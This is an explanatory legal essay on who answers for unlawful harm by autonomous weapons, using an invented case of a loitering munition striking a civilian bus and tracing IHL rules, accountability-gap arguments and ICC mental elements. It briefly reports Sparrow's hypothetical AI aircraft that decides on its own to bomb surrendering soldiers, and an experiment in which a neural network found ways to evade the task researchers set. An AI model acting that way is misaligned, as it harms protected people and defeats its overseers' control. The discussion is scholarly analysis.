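# Responsibility for unlawful harm by autonomous weapons, and what weapons review records can prove

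## Autonomous weapons and the law that binds the people who use them

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. A person still switches the weapon on, and usually chooses the area, the hours and the kind of target, but nobody approves each strike. International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs the conduct of armed conflict and protects people who are not, or no longer, fighting, applies to these weapons as it does to rifles and artillery. Its duties fall on human beings, States and the other parties to a conflict. So when an AWS kills civilians, the legal inquiry looks mainly at the deployer, the commander or operator who decided to use the weapon in that place, at that time, against that kind of target, and then at the State whose forces the deployer serves in.

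### What counts as an autonomous weapon

States have discussed these weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026 their Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) adopted a characterisation of *lethal* autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) by consensus. It describes such a system as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" that can identify, select and engage targets without intervention by its operator and "in a way that results in loss of life". The text does not bind States, which have given themselves two more years to develop an instrument, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported.

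Some of this wording is looser than it looks. The legal scholar Aurel Sari, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), compares it with earlier drafts, which required components to be "functionally integrated" with the weapon. Those drafts excluded a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. Sari argues that under the new wording, a sensor or data-processing node might count as part of an AWS merely because it can send data to one, and States might then have to put it through the legal review required for new weapons. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, object to the phrase about loss of life because many systems built only to hit equipment can also kill, for instance when debris from an intercepted missile falls on a town.

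*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021) uses the term AWS without "lethal" because lethality depends on how people use a weapon, not on its design, and because a weapon can do unlawful harm without killing anyone. Responsibility is a problem because of how an AWS works, which the paper also describes. Engineers give the weapon target profiles, which are patterns its sensors and software can recognise. Something in the surroundings then triggers the attack, whereas the user's own input triggers an ordinary weapon. The user therefore commits to force earlier, on assumptions about what the scene will look like later, and may not know the exact target, place or time.

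GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' December 2025 draft, keeps a system within its characterisation of autonomous weapons even if an operator sets the parameters of its targets in advance, such as their type. The September text has since replaced that draft. A remotely operated drone can fall outside the characterisation because a person may make every decision on targeting and force, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. The American categories similarly depend mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, and much less on how sophisticated the technology is, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). Lundgren and Wood can therefore count landmines under the American definition.

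Real systems differ in how much a person decides before the weapon acts. One version of the US Army's ATACMS missile was designed to carry six BAT anti-armour submunitions to ranges of 190 miles. With this class of weapon, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021), a human operator selects a concentrated group of targets, and each submunition then picks out and attacks one vehicle in the group. People still dispute whether choosing the group counts as choosing the target. At the 2026 talks, Pakistan's delegate warned that if "group" could mean anything matching a data profile, weapons that pick their own victims within the profile would escape regulation. A participant reported this exchange in OhmyNews' *10년 끌다 30시간 벼락치기... AI 살상무기 문턱 낮아졌다* and added that the looser wording survived.

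Many navies mount the Phalanx gun on ships to defend against incoming missiles and aircraft, and it has been in use for decades. The US Navy describes it as performing its own search, detection and evaluation of threats, according to the Leiden dissertation chapter *Typology of Autonomous Weapon Systems*. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, explains why weapons of this sort raise fewer worries than newer ones. The user is on the spot, can see the situation change and can switch the system off. The target profile, a projectile in the sky, is also simple, so an operator can understand what might set the weapon off.

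A loitering munition flies over an area, often far from its user, until it finds a target, and then dives into it. Some models wait for an operator's approval, but IAI, which makes Israel's Harpy, describes it as fully autonomous. The Congressional Research Service (2021) lists Chile and China among the countries to which Israel has exported the Harpy.

### The three rules on attacks

The most important rules governing an attack are distinction, proportionality and precautions. They appear in their fullest form in Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. Some military powers, including the United States, never ratified the Protocol but accept the core of these rules as customary law.

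Under the rule of *distinction*, attackers may target only combatants and military objectives, not civilians or civilian objects. They must also not use a weapon that they cannot aim at a specific military objective or whose effects they cannot limit as the law requires, because such attacks are indiscriminate. An object becomes a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. A tank qualifies by its nature, but a bus qualifies only while soldiers are using it or plan to. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) discusses a bus that carried troops but returned to civilian use before the strike. The ICRC wants States to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature,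 because the status of those objects is far less likely to change between launch and impact.

*Proportionality* applies once the target is lawful. Commanders must not launch an attack if they may expect it to cause civilian deaths, injuries or damage that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. There is no formula for "excessive". Commanders have to compare two unlike things, based on what they could reasonably know before the attack, not on how it turned out.

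The rule of *precautions* requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimize civilian harm, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or the harm would be excessive. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including military needs. The duty to call off an attack is hard to meet with an AWS, because a munition may be out of radio contact when a school bus turns into the street.

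The simplest reason the rules bind people and not machines is that expecting, anticipating, verifying and choosing are things people do. The experts state in the December 2025 draft that IHL imposes obligations on States, parties to armed conflict and individuals, "not on machines", and that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. Hughes (2020), in the doctoral thesis *Law, life, death, responsibility, and control*, starts from the same fact but points out a difficulty it causes. The existing rules assume a human who applies them and answers for violations, while an AWS takes over part of what the fighter used to do.

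It is unsettled how much of the judging a person must do personally. Boulanin and colleagues describe two readings of IHL. On the first, only effects matter, so an army may divide the work between humans and machines however it likes as long as the expected and actual results are lawful. On the second, human beings must also make certain evaluations themselves. The September 2026 text leans somewhat towards the second reading. According to OhmyNews, Ireland and Norway pressed for a sentence requiring human beings, however they exercise control, to use their judgement to work out which measures are needed for compliance and then to carry them out.

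Boulanin and colleagues conclude that, even on the permissive reading, lawful use requires that people can foresee the weapon's effects, limit them as the law requires, and trace what happened back to the humans responsible. All of this depends on information about the weapon, and diplomats have not made that information easier to demand. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reported that the final text dropped the drafts' references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

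### An invented case

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a weapons review, which is a State's legal assessment of whether its forces could lawfully use a new weapon. The review record consists of the test data, legal opinion, approval decisions and conditions of use that the review relies on or produces. The conditions of use are the limits on targets, terrain, duration and supervision within which the reviewers approved the weapon.

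Suppose a State acquires a loitering munition that searches for armoured vehicles and attacks them without human approval. The State's reviewers approve it for attacks on armoured vehicles in open country. In tests, it made a wrong identification in 2% of engagements in open country and 15% in towns. A commander later uses it in a town, and it strikes a civilian bus.

The munition mistook something else for an armoured vehicle and attacked it in about one in fifty engagements in open country and about one in seven in towns. These rates do not translate directly into deaths, because the object attacked may be a wreck, an empty lorry or a bus full of passengers. The ICRC's bus example raises a different problem, because the weapon in it recognises the bus correctly but the bus is no longer a lawful target. The hypothetical case does not specify what the commander had read, what other weapons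 were available, or why the attack could not wait.

### Harm, breach, war crime, malfunction

The death of the passengers does not by itself establish that anyone broke the law, and small changes to the facts bring out why.

In open country again, the munition hits a tank, and the blast also kills a farmer on the road beside it. The farmer's death is *lawful harm* if the commander took the feasible precautions and the expected civilian harm was not excessive compared with the military value of destroying the tank. IHL limits the killing of civilians in war but does not forbid every attack that causes civilian deaths.

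In the town, the commander commits a *breach of IHL* by failing to take feasible precautions if a weapon with a live camera was available and would have done the job, or if a look at the street would have shown it full of traffic, and the commander sent the munition anyway. This is a breach even if the munition hits nobody. Using the weapon outside its conditions of use is strong evidence of such a failure, but it is not automatically a breach, because the State sets those conditions itself and they may be stricter than the law. No treaty sets an error rate above which a weapon becomes unlawful, so a 15% error rate does not settle the matter either. Lawyers also disagree about honest mistakes. Some say a State has broken no rule if its soldiers reasonably but wrongly took the bus for a military vehicle, while others say it has still unlawfully attacked civilians.

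A *war crime* is a serious violation for which international law makes the individual criminally liable. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court (ICC), it is a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians and, in an international conflict, to launch an attack knowing that the incidental civilian harm will be clearly excessive. The Statute does not list failure to take precautions as a crime. A prosecutor would need to prove the mental element, meaning the intent, knowledge or other state of mind that the crime requires, and carelessness with the munition would not be enough. The case is clear if the commander knew that only buses were running in that street and sent the munition to hit one, but much harder if the commander merely ignored the test results.

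Finally, a weapon can fail. Suppose a control fin snaps on a munition that the State has tested and maintained properly, and the munition falls on a farmhouse miles from any target. Nobody attacked the farmhouse and no feasible precaution would have saved it, so this is a *malfunction that breaches no law*, however dreadful the result. States sometimes pay the families in such cases without admitting fault. The commander's defence may argue that the bus case was also a malfunction, but the testers had measured that error and found it about seven times as frequent in towns. A measured and recorded error is a known property of the weapon, and a commander who knows of it, or ought to, has to allow for it as they would for the blast radius of a bomb. Whether the bus case is a breach or an accident therefore depends heavily on who had the figure.

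### Individuals and States

One of the two main kinds of legal responsibility for a strike like this is *individual criminal responsibility*, which applies to a person. A military court, an ordinary national court or, where it has jurisdiction, the ICC may try the commander, and the prosecution must prove both what the commander did and the mental element of the crime. Others can also be liable, such as an officer who ordered the attack or, under certain conditions, a superior who failed to prevent or punish it. The penalty is usually prison. Armies can also discipline a soldier for conduct well short of a crime.

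*State responsibility* falls on the State as a whole when conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Attribution is seldom difficult with regular forces, because under Additional Protocol I a party to a conflict is responsible for all acts of the members of its armed forces. No one has to prove that a particular person meant to do wrong, unless the rule in question depends on intent. A responsible State must stop the violation and make reparation, which may include compensation for the passengers' families, but State responsibility carries no prison sentence.

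Individual and State responsibility can exist together or separately. A court might acquit the commander while the State still owes compensation for failing to take precautions, and a conviction would not end the State's obligation to pay it. An AWS further complicates individual responsibility because the commander was not the only person whose choices led to the bus being hit. Testers measured the errors, reviewers wrote the conditions of use, and someone decided what to pass on to units in the field. Boulanin and colleagues list as an open question whether responsibility for the decision to employ an AWS rests with one person or several and, if several, how their contributions combine.

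## Why responsibility for unlawful harm is hard to assign

If a soldier deliberately shoots a civilian, the prosecutor at least knows whom to charge. In the invented case, the munition struck a bus that nobody had selected as a target, and several people had contributed to the strike. Writers on autonomous weapons call this problem an *accountability gap*, meaning that unlawful harm occurs but in practice nobody can hold any person or State responsible for it.

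The argument that autonomous weapons will open such a gap has three premises:

1. People are responsible for harm only if they had enough control over it, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and could have acted otherwise.
2. Some machines act in ways that none of the people involved control to that degree.
3. Somebody must be responsible when people die unlawfully in war.

Anyone who accepts all three premises has a strong reason to keep such machines out of war. But the premises come from different authors, who had different machines in mind.

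### The argument and its sources

The two premises about control come from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which is mostly about lifts, toy dogs and medical software. Matthias says that the operating manual for an ordinary machine determines who has control, because it sets out what the machine will do in normal use. Operators who follow the manual accept responsibility for the results, and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine does something else. If people burn down their house with a candle, they are to blame, but if the candle explodes, the maker is to blame.

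Responsibility is harder to assign when machines keep learning in use. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that photographs the ground it crosses, records how hard each stretch was to cross, and uses those records to steer until it falls into a hole. The operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can reply that the method was sound and that the rover acted on experience it gathered on Mars. Neural networks add to the problem because engineers cannot tell by inspecting a network what it has learned or failed to learn. They can only give it test inputs and watch the output, and the results go out of date if the network keeps learning by trial and error. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over such machines to be justly responsible for what they do, but he thinks it unrealistic to give them up.

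In a footnote, he rejects statistics as a solution. He says that knowing 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance does not rule out errors, so it does not answer the question of responsibility. This is probably the weakest step in his argument when applied to weapons. A commander who knows that a weapon has a 15% error rate cannot tell which engagement will go wrong, but people are often responsible for running a risk when they know the odds. Drunk drivers, for example, are responsible even though they cannot know in advance whom they will hit.

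Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning lift without a proper warning in the manual, and he excuses the programmer of a cancer-screening system if its limitations are clearly known beforehand. A weapon's conditions of use serve much the same purpose as a manual. By Matthias's reasoning, a commander who sends the munition into a town, outside those conditions, cannot pass the blame to the manufacturer. If the munition's software does not change after testing, the commander launches the same weapon that the testers measured.

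Robert Sparrow argues in *Killer Robots* (2007) that nobody can fight a just war unless someone can be responsible for the deaths in it, above all the deaths of civilians. In his view, killing enemies without anyone being answerable treats them like vermin, and their relatives are entitled to know who is responsible and why it happened. Responsibility also matters in practice, because no one can prosecute war crimes without identifying the culprits. Sparrow accepts that nobody is to blame for some accidents, but he objects to weapons whose nature typically makes it impossible to find a responsible person, including anti-personnel mines.

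Sparrow imagines an aircraft, run by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned. It understood the situation and chose to attack, perhaps because guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or as revenge for destroyed robots. A human who did this would face a war crimes charge. In Sparrow's view, the more a machine's actions stem from its own ends, the less its programmers or the officer who sent it are responsible for them.

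That aircraft is very different from a munition that confuses a bus with an armoured vehicle. Sparrow says that fire-and-forget weapons, which reach their target without further control, raise no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons. He also thinks that having a human operator approve each use of lethal force would avoid the problem in the short to medium term, although he expects the quickening pace of battle to push the operator out of the decision.

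Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, gave the argument a legal form. States must prosecute grave breaches of the Geneva Conventions, such as wilfully targeting civilians, and human rights law gives victims a right to a remedy. Punishment also deters others and acknowledges that the victim was wronged. Human Rights Watch accepts that the State using the weapon would be relatively easy to hold responsible, but it wants individuals held responsible too and argues that they usually would not be. It therefore calls for a ban on weapons that select and engage targets without meaningful human control. In 2015, it wrote that such weapons did not yet exist and described the Phalanx gun as a precursor, so its argument concerns a narrower class than the AWS defined earlier.

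### The reasons for excusing each candidate

Human Rights Watch argues that putting the machine on trial would achieve nothing. A robot has no intentions and could neither fear nor notice punishment, and international criminal courts generally try only human beings. Sparrow also finds it hard to see how anyone could hold even far more capable machines responsible. He places them in a grey area between systems whose behaviour others determine and full moral agents.

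Programmers may neither intend nor foresee the harm, and they know less than the user about the conditions the weapon will meet. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Accountability* (McDougall, 2019), drawing on work by Tim McFarland and Tim McCormack, explains why charging them with assisting a war crime is also difficult. The prosecutor would have to connect the programming with an armed conflict, although programmers will usually have finished their work before the war began. The prosecutor would also have to show that someone else committed a crime and that the programmers acted for the purpose of helping it. If a programmer deliberately makes a weapon target civilians, however, a court could find that the programmer committed the crime through a commander who knew nothing about it.

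The *manufacturer* would mainly face civil claims. Human Rights Watch examined the law of the United States, which it considers friendly to plaintiffs. Contractors there are immune if they build a weapon to the government's specifications without deliberately misleading the military. Without that immunity, victims' families would still have to show that the weapon was defective. A civilian's death does not prove a defect, because the weapon may have acted within the law, or a programmer may have failed to plan for the situation. The complexity of the software makes a defect even harder to prove.

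An operator who only switches the weapon on has not chosen the target. Some operators can veto a strike, but McDougall points out that the weapon may act too quickly for them to intervene and that they may have no source of information other than the weapon. If they made no real decision about the target, a prosecutor cannot prove that they intended to attack civilians. Responsibility is easy to assign when an operator deliberately enters unlawful targeting instructions.

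That leaves the commander, who did not order the weapon to hit the bus. According to Human Rights Watch, the commander's direct liability depends on whether deploying the weapon amounted to an intention to commit an indiscriminate attack. The separate rule that makes commanders liable for their subordinates' crimes does not fit well, because a machine cannot commit a crime. McDougall, however, describes two situations in which a commander would face a serious risk of liability. In one, the commander knows that the weapon cannot reliably tell who is taking part in the fighting and still sends it into an area full of civilians. In the other, a programming error makes the weapon strike indiscriminately, and the commander keeps using it after the error becomes apparent.

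Most excuses for the people who might be held responsible are therefore claims about what someone knew or could have foreseen, and test results can contradict such claims. Human Rights Watch warns that judges who know little about robotics may hesitate to question a commander who says the weapon's behaviour was unforeseeable. They would have less reason to hesitate if the commander's own army had measured that behaviour beforehand.

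### Five ways a case can fail

The passengers' families might never see anyone convicted, for any of five reasons. Perhaps nobody was at fault, or someone was, but below the level the crime requires. The fault may be spread over many people. It may be impossible to prove. Or there may be enough proof, but nobody prosecutes. Discussions of the accountability gap often fail to distinguish these reasons, although better evidence would help with only some of them.

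McDougall imagines a case in which nobody is at fault. A future weapon has passed its Article 36 review, and testing has shown that forces can use it lawfully. Nobody has programmed or used it to break the law. Then, because of machine learning, it does something nobody predicted and unlawfully kills civilians before anyone has a realistic chance to stop it. Probably nobody had the state of mind that a war crime requires. Even if recklessness were enough, she doubts that deploying the weapon would count as unreasonable.

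McFarland denies that a lawful deployment can leave a gap in responsibility. In a passage that McDougall quotes, he argues that if nobody could take sufficient precautions to ensure that the weapon struck only legal targets, using it was itself illegal. If somebody did take those precautions, they had control over the weapon, and that control closes the gap. McFarland's chapter *Accountability* (2020) also rejects the suggestion that autonomy would create a gap that robs the law of its power to guide conduct. A speaker at an expert meeting reported in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) similarly said that a weapon might be "unlawfully autonomous" if its users could not reasonably predict that it would comply with international humanitarian law (IHL).

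McDougall replies that the law does not require a 100% success rate. Human soldiers make mistakes in hard cases, and no software test can be exhaustive. She cites an experiment in which researchers at Stanford and Google trained a neural network to turn aerial photographs into street maps and back. The network found ways to avoid the task that the researchers' instructions had not ruled out. Michael Schmitt, a legal scholar, once called the idea of weapons taking on a life of their own a Hollywood invention, but he later wrote that very advanced learning systems concerned him.

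McFarland's argument is stronger as an account of IHL than as an answer for criminal courts, since failing to take precautions is not a crime under the Rome Statute. The State may still be responsible, but he finds that State responsibility is unlikely to be enough to restrain violations. McDougall stipulates that the deaths in her scenario are unlawful, but lawyers who excuse reasonable mistakes would find no violation, and so no responsibility to assign.

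Better evidence can show whether anyone was culpable in a particular case, but it can't make someone culpable if no one was. The test report would probably show that someone was culpable in the bus case.

### Machine mistakes and human mistakes

Kevin Jon Heller's *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) questions whether deaths for which no one is criminally responsible count against autonomous weapons in particular. Soldiers already kill civilians without committing a crime, for example when they attack a vehicle they genuinely but wrongly believe is an enemy tank, or launch a normally reliable missile that malfunctions. For Heller, the responsibility gap created by autonomous weapons is a concern only if it is larger than the one that exists when States use only human soldiers. He expects it to be smaller because he thinks autonomous weapons will misidentify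 fewer targets.

Human Rights Watch compared the machine with a soldier who commits a crime. A court can convict that soldier even if the commander had no warning. If a machine does the same thing, Human Rights Watch says, nobody is criminally responsible until the commander has been put on notice, and the machine may do it repeatedly in the meantime. Which comparison is fair depends on the weapon. Sparrow's aircraft is like the criminal, but a munition that mistakes a bus for an armoured vehicle is like Heller's soldier, who makes a mistake. Heller's comparison therefore suits existing weapons better. However, commanders rarely have a figure for how often a particular soldier will misidentify a vehicle, whereas testers can measure how often a munition does so before anyone uses it, because munitions of the same model share the same software.

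In *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, a 2025 reply in the Harvard National Security Journal, Marta Bo accepts that war already has an accountability gap but disputes Heller's comparison. There are no good statistics on human targeting errors to compare with machine errors. Accuracy rates are measured on sample data that may not resemble the next battle. People and software also make mistakes together, because people label the training data and choose the target profiles, while software increasingly proposes targets to people. The lack of statistics equally weakens Heller's prediction that AWS will shrink the gap and the claim that they will widen it.

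Bo also objects to treating the present gap as a benchmark. She asks whether people too often use the word "mistake" to conceal systemic failures in targeting. This is her most persuasive point, because comparing autonomous weapons with human soldiers does little to show whether the deaths caused by either were avoidable. Heller's *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025) closed the journal's symposium.

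### Fault below the criminal threshold

Suppose the commander had read the 15% figure and sent the munition into the town anyway, hoping it would cause no unlawful harm. This may be recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk that a prohibited result will occur. The ICC generally requires the accused to have meant the result or been virtually certain of it. Even a perfect review record would not help the prosecutor prove this, and the defence might rely on it, since a 15% chance of error is far from certainty. Solving this problem would require a different legal rule.

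Several scholars have proposed a lower mental element. Geoffrey Corn would make the officials who procure and field the weapon liable for objectively foreseeable failures in the review process. Neha Jain would hold the commander who authorises the weapon for a particular operation liable if that person should have been aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Critics fear that a lower mental element would make scapegoats of people who are not truly culpable. McDougall, who discusses both proposals, agrees that the person who approves a weapon may bear more responsibility than the one who switches it on, but points out that neither proposal covers cases in which everybody took proper care.

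Hin-Yan Liu would go further and make it a crime to bring such systems onto the battlefield at all, by analogy with the ban on recruiting child soldiers. McDougall says this would close the responsibility gap only by effectively banning AWS.

She argues that an accountability gap is a poor guide to whether States should prohibit or restrict AWS, because States can amend criminal law if they want someone always to be responsible. She represented Australia in negotiations on new war crimes at the ICC, and reports that most governments there looked for an existing prohibition before agreeing to a crime. She therefore thinks States should first settle what IHL forbids. She adds that if armies had to give up every practice that can kill civilians unlawfully without anyone being convicted, they would also have to give up human soldiers.

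Jain is right that no legal obstacle prevents an amendment, though she admits that agreement among States may be exceedingly difficult. A new crime would also not normally apply to earlier strikes. If States adopted a rule like hers, the review record would become far more important, because a prosecutor would need to show what risk the authorising commander should have seen.

### Many hands, missing proof and no prosecutor

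Responsibility can also disappear in a long chain of decisions. Bo quotes Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan on ordinary air strikes, where the specialist who prepares the target may feel that the commander forced an unrealistic casualty estimate, while the commander believes that the information was sound. Each can blame the other or the intelligence. An AWS adds programmers, data labellers, testers and reviewers to the chain, and Human Rights Watch expects operators and programmers to blame one another.

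Courts may instead blame the person most directly involved. Bo cites research on aviation accidents that found responsibility remained focused on the pilot even as automated systems took over more of the flying. In the bus case, the person most directly involved is the commander, who may never have received the test results.

Better evidence only partly solves this problem. Documents may show that the testers reported the error rate, that the reviewers wrote it into the conditions of use, and that a headquarters left it out of the instructions to the unit. A court can then shift its attention from the commander to the headquarters. But if ten people each made a small, excusable error, even a complete set of documents will prove only that, and no one's share may be large enough for a conviction.

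Evidence helps most when somebody is guilty but nobody can prove it. Investigators need the weapon's test results, proof that the commander received them, and the *mission log* (the data recorded during use, including settings, sensor inputs, target classifications, human inputs and engagements). With these, they may be able to rule out a mechanical failure and establish what the commander had set the weapon to do. Even then, Bo warns that it may be impossible to trace the cause of a strike if the weapon uses certain opaque AI methods. Human Rights Watch also foresees an obstacle in civil cases, where a government would probably claim that the technology is a state secret.

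Sometimes nobody brings a case that a prosecutor could prove. Criminal cases about unlawful attacks in combat are rare, which Bo attributes partly to a lack of political will and to the belief that some civilian harm is inevitable. When she wrote in 2025, nobody had yet prosecuted a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon system or another AI-enabled targeting system. McDougall observes that many States see justice as something for other people's conduct and wars. Civil suits may also be blocked. Human Rights Watch recounts that after the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, US government immunity prevented the passengers' heirs from suing the United States.

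Evidence cannot compel a government to prosecute, though publishing it may make inaction harder to defend. Victims' families or a journalist would first have to obtain the evidence, and the armed forces whose members would stand trial usually hold the weapons review record.

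## What must be proved about the deployer's state of mind

Suppose the families obtain the review record and a prosecutor charges the commander who sent the munition into the town. At most, the record can prove that the commander knew the weapon would misidentify its target in about 15% of engagements there. Whether that is enough to convict depends on the crime and the court. The ICC would probably acquit on that evidence alone, but a court that applied Additional Protocol I as the Yugoslavia tribunal (ICTY) interpreted it might convict.

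### What each crime requires

The obvious charge is attacking civilians. ICC judges work from the Elements of Crimes, a list that the Court's member States adopted. For this crime, as McDougall sets it out, a prosecutor must prove that:

1. the accused directed an attack;
2. the object of the attack was a civilian population, or individual civilians taking no direct part in the fighting;
3. the accused intended those civilians to be the object of the attack;
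4. the attack took place in the context of an armed conflict and was associated with it; and
5. the accused knew the facts that made it an armed conflict.

The last two elements are easy to prove against an officer serving in a war. Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, argues that the first is easy too, because whoever sends the weapon directs the attack, even if software picks the target. A malfunction makes no more difference than it would with an ordinary missile. The attack need not have killed anyone. The third element is the hard one to prove, because the commander meant to hit armoured vehicles.

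The other possible charge is launching a disproportionate attack. Here, the prosecutor must prove that:

1. the accused launched an attack;
2. the attack would cause incidental harm to civilians, civilian objects or the environment that was clearly excessive compared with the concrete and direct overall military advantage anticipated;
3. the accused knew that it would cause such harm, and to that extent; and
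4. the same two conditions about the armed conflict hold, and the conflict is between States.

SIPRI's *Retaining Human Responsibility in Development and Use of AWS* (2022) points out that the ICC's threshold of "clearly excessive" harm is higher than that of the corresponding crime in Additional Protocol I, which requires only "excessive" harm. It is also unclear whether the accused must personally have thought the harm excessive. A footnote to the Elements of Crimes requires the accused to have made that value judgement, based on the information available at the time. However, van der Wilt's *Towards a Better Understanding of the Concept of 'Indiscriminate Attack'* (2021) says that courts tend to compare the accused with a reasonable commander, because a purely personal test would be unmanageable.

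The bus case fits neither crime well. The commander was not aiming at civilians, and the passengers' deaths were not incidental to the destruction of a tank, because there was no tank. IHL treats such cases as indiscriminate attacks, but SIPRI notes that neither the ICC Statute nor the Protocol defines a specific war crime of that name. Van der Wilt explains that the IHL category covers several states of mind, from malice through callous disregard for civilian lives to knowingly excessive harm. A commander who sends an error-prone weapon into a town without much caring what it hits falls in the middle of that range. ICC prosecutors have to charge each indiscriminate attack as either a direct attack on civilians or a disproportionate attack on a military target.

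### Article 30 and virtual certainty

Article 30 of the ICC Statute sets the mental element for every crime that does not have its own. The accused must have acted with "intent and knowledge", which have different meanings for different parts of a crime:

- **Conduct:** the accused must mean to engage in it.
- **Consequence:** the accused must mean to cause it, or be aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events".
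- **Circumstance:** the accused must be aware that it exists.

The second half of the rule on consequences covers what lawyers call *oblique intent*. A man who blows up an airliner to collect the insurance on its cargo may not want to kill the passengers, but he knows that they will die, and the law treats him as intending to kill them.

The ICC's judges disagreed at first about how sure the accused must be that a crime will result. In 2007, the judges who confirmed the charges against Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, accepted *dolus eventualis*, a civil-law concept in which a person foresees a possible result and reconciles himself to it. In 2009, a different panel rejected this standard in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, another Congolese leader. It stressed the word "will" in Article 30 and noted that the drafters had dropped recklessness during the negotiations. In 2014, the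 trial judges in the case of Germain Katanga, another Congolese militia leader, required "virtual certainty", and the Appeals Chamber used the same standard in Lubanga's case later that year. The House of Lords had already used the phrase in English law, in its 1998 decision *Woollin*.

Virtual certainty is a much stricter test than awareness of a risk, though no one has attached a percentage to it. Rethinking SLIC, a law blog, gives the example of a weapon that keeps learning as it roams and comes to mistake a group of civilians for combatants. A commander who was aware of that risk might be guilty under a dolus eventualis standard, but not under Article 30.

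The virtual certainty standard may not apply to the crime of attacking civilians, because it covers only consequences, and the Katanga judges held that making civilians the object of the attack is part of the conduct. On that view, as McDougall reports it, the accused must have meant to attack civilians, and being sure that the weapon would hit some of them would not be enough. Van der Wilt disagrees and thinks the crime also covers an attacker who does not want to hit civilians but is virtually certain of doing so.

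If applied without limits, van der Wilt's reading would make lawful strikes criminal whenever they were certain to kill some bystanders, because certainty alone would make those civilians the object of the attack. He says that the crimes of attacking civilians and of launching a disproportionate attack differ in the attacker's primary target, because the law has to separate criminal excess from lawful incidental harm. His reading therefore works best where there is no military target, as when a commander knows that every vehicle in the street is a civilian bus.

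Virtual certainty, which describes how sure the accused was about what would happen, is also easy to confuse with proof beyond reasonable doubt, which describes how sure the judges must be of the accused's guilt. Abhimanyu George Jain (2021), in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes*, reports that people who put a number on the criminal standard of proof usually choose 90–95%, although research suggests that juries often convict at a perceived probability of 50–75%. He argues that the standard is less rigid than lawyers claim and varies with the context. That flexibility might help a prosecutor prove that the commander had read the test report, but a 15% risk is still not a virtual certainty, however sure the judges are that the commander knew of it.

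### Mistake of fact

A commander might claim to have believed that the weapon would find tanks. Under Article 32 of the Statute, a mistake of fact excludes responsibility only if it negates the mental element. In practice, this adds little to Article 30. If the accused did not know that the people under attack were civilians, the prosecutor has failed to prove the crime, whether or not the defence calls this a mistake of fact.

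The mistake does not have to be reasonable, because Article 30 concerns what the accused actually knew. But judges consider how reasonable a belief is when deciding whether the accused really held it. According to van der Wilt, the trial judges in the case of Bosco Ntaganda, whose fighters shot people fleeing into the forest, found that no reasonable person could have believed those people were taking part in the fighting.

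The defence of mistake of fact fits autonomous weapons slightly awkwardly. A soldier who fires at a bus, thinking it is a tank, has a false belief about that bus. A commander whose autonomous munition hits a bus that nobody had looked at has no belief about that bus, only a general belief that the munition would probably hit the right targets. The test report cannot disprove this general belief, because the munition was right 85% of the time. But it can show that the commander knew how often the munition would be wrong, and so cannot claim to have trusted it completely.

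Article 32 provides a narrower defence for mistakes of law than for mistakes of fact. A commander who believed that no court would treat a 15% error rate as criminal has no defence on that ground, unless the mistake negates the mental element of the crime.

### "Wilfully" in Additional Protocol I

Article 85 of Additional Protocol I requires a different state of mind: attacking civilians is a grave breach, and so a war crime, if the attacker acts "wilfully" and causes death or serious injury. Several ICTY judgments interpreted this rule. The most important for a reckless deployer is *Galić* (2003), about how Bosnian Serb forces sniped at and shelled Sarajevo.

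The *Galić* trial judges held that "wilfully" includes recklessness but not mere negligence. Gaeta explains the case law by dividing the crime into two parts. The attacker must intend the attack, but need only be reckless about whether its target was civilian. She cites a passage in *Galić* under which it is enough that the attacker "should have been aware" of the victims' civilian status. Read alone, those words come close to negligence. A Bosnian court took a similar approach in 2009 when it convicted an officer, Novak Đukić.

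Other ICTY judgments were stricter or left the point open. In the case about the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, the trial judges found that the attackers had directly intended to hit it, and did not decide whether a lesser mental state would have been enough, according to van der Wilt. Medieval walls clearly marked the area, so a claim to have been aiming at soldiers was not credible. The tribunal therefore rarely tested recklessness on a case like that of the bus, in which the attacker actually wanted to hit a military target.

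Under the *Galić* standard, the prosecutor would still need to show that the risk was unjustified. Bo finds no consensus on whether an error rate of 50% or 70% would make a weapon indiscriminate in itself. In the bus case, a court could reasonably call the launch reckless if the commander knew the conditions of use and the error rate for towns, and had no urgent reason to use the munition there.

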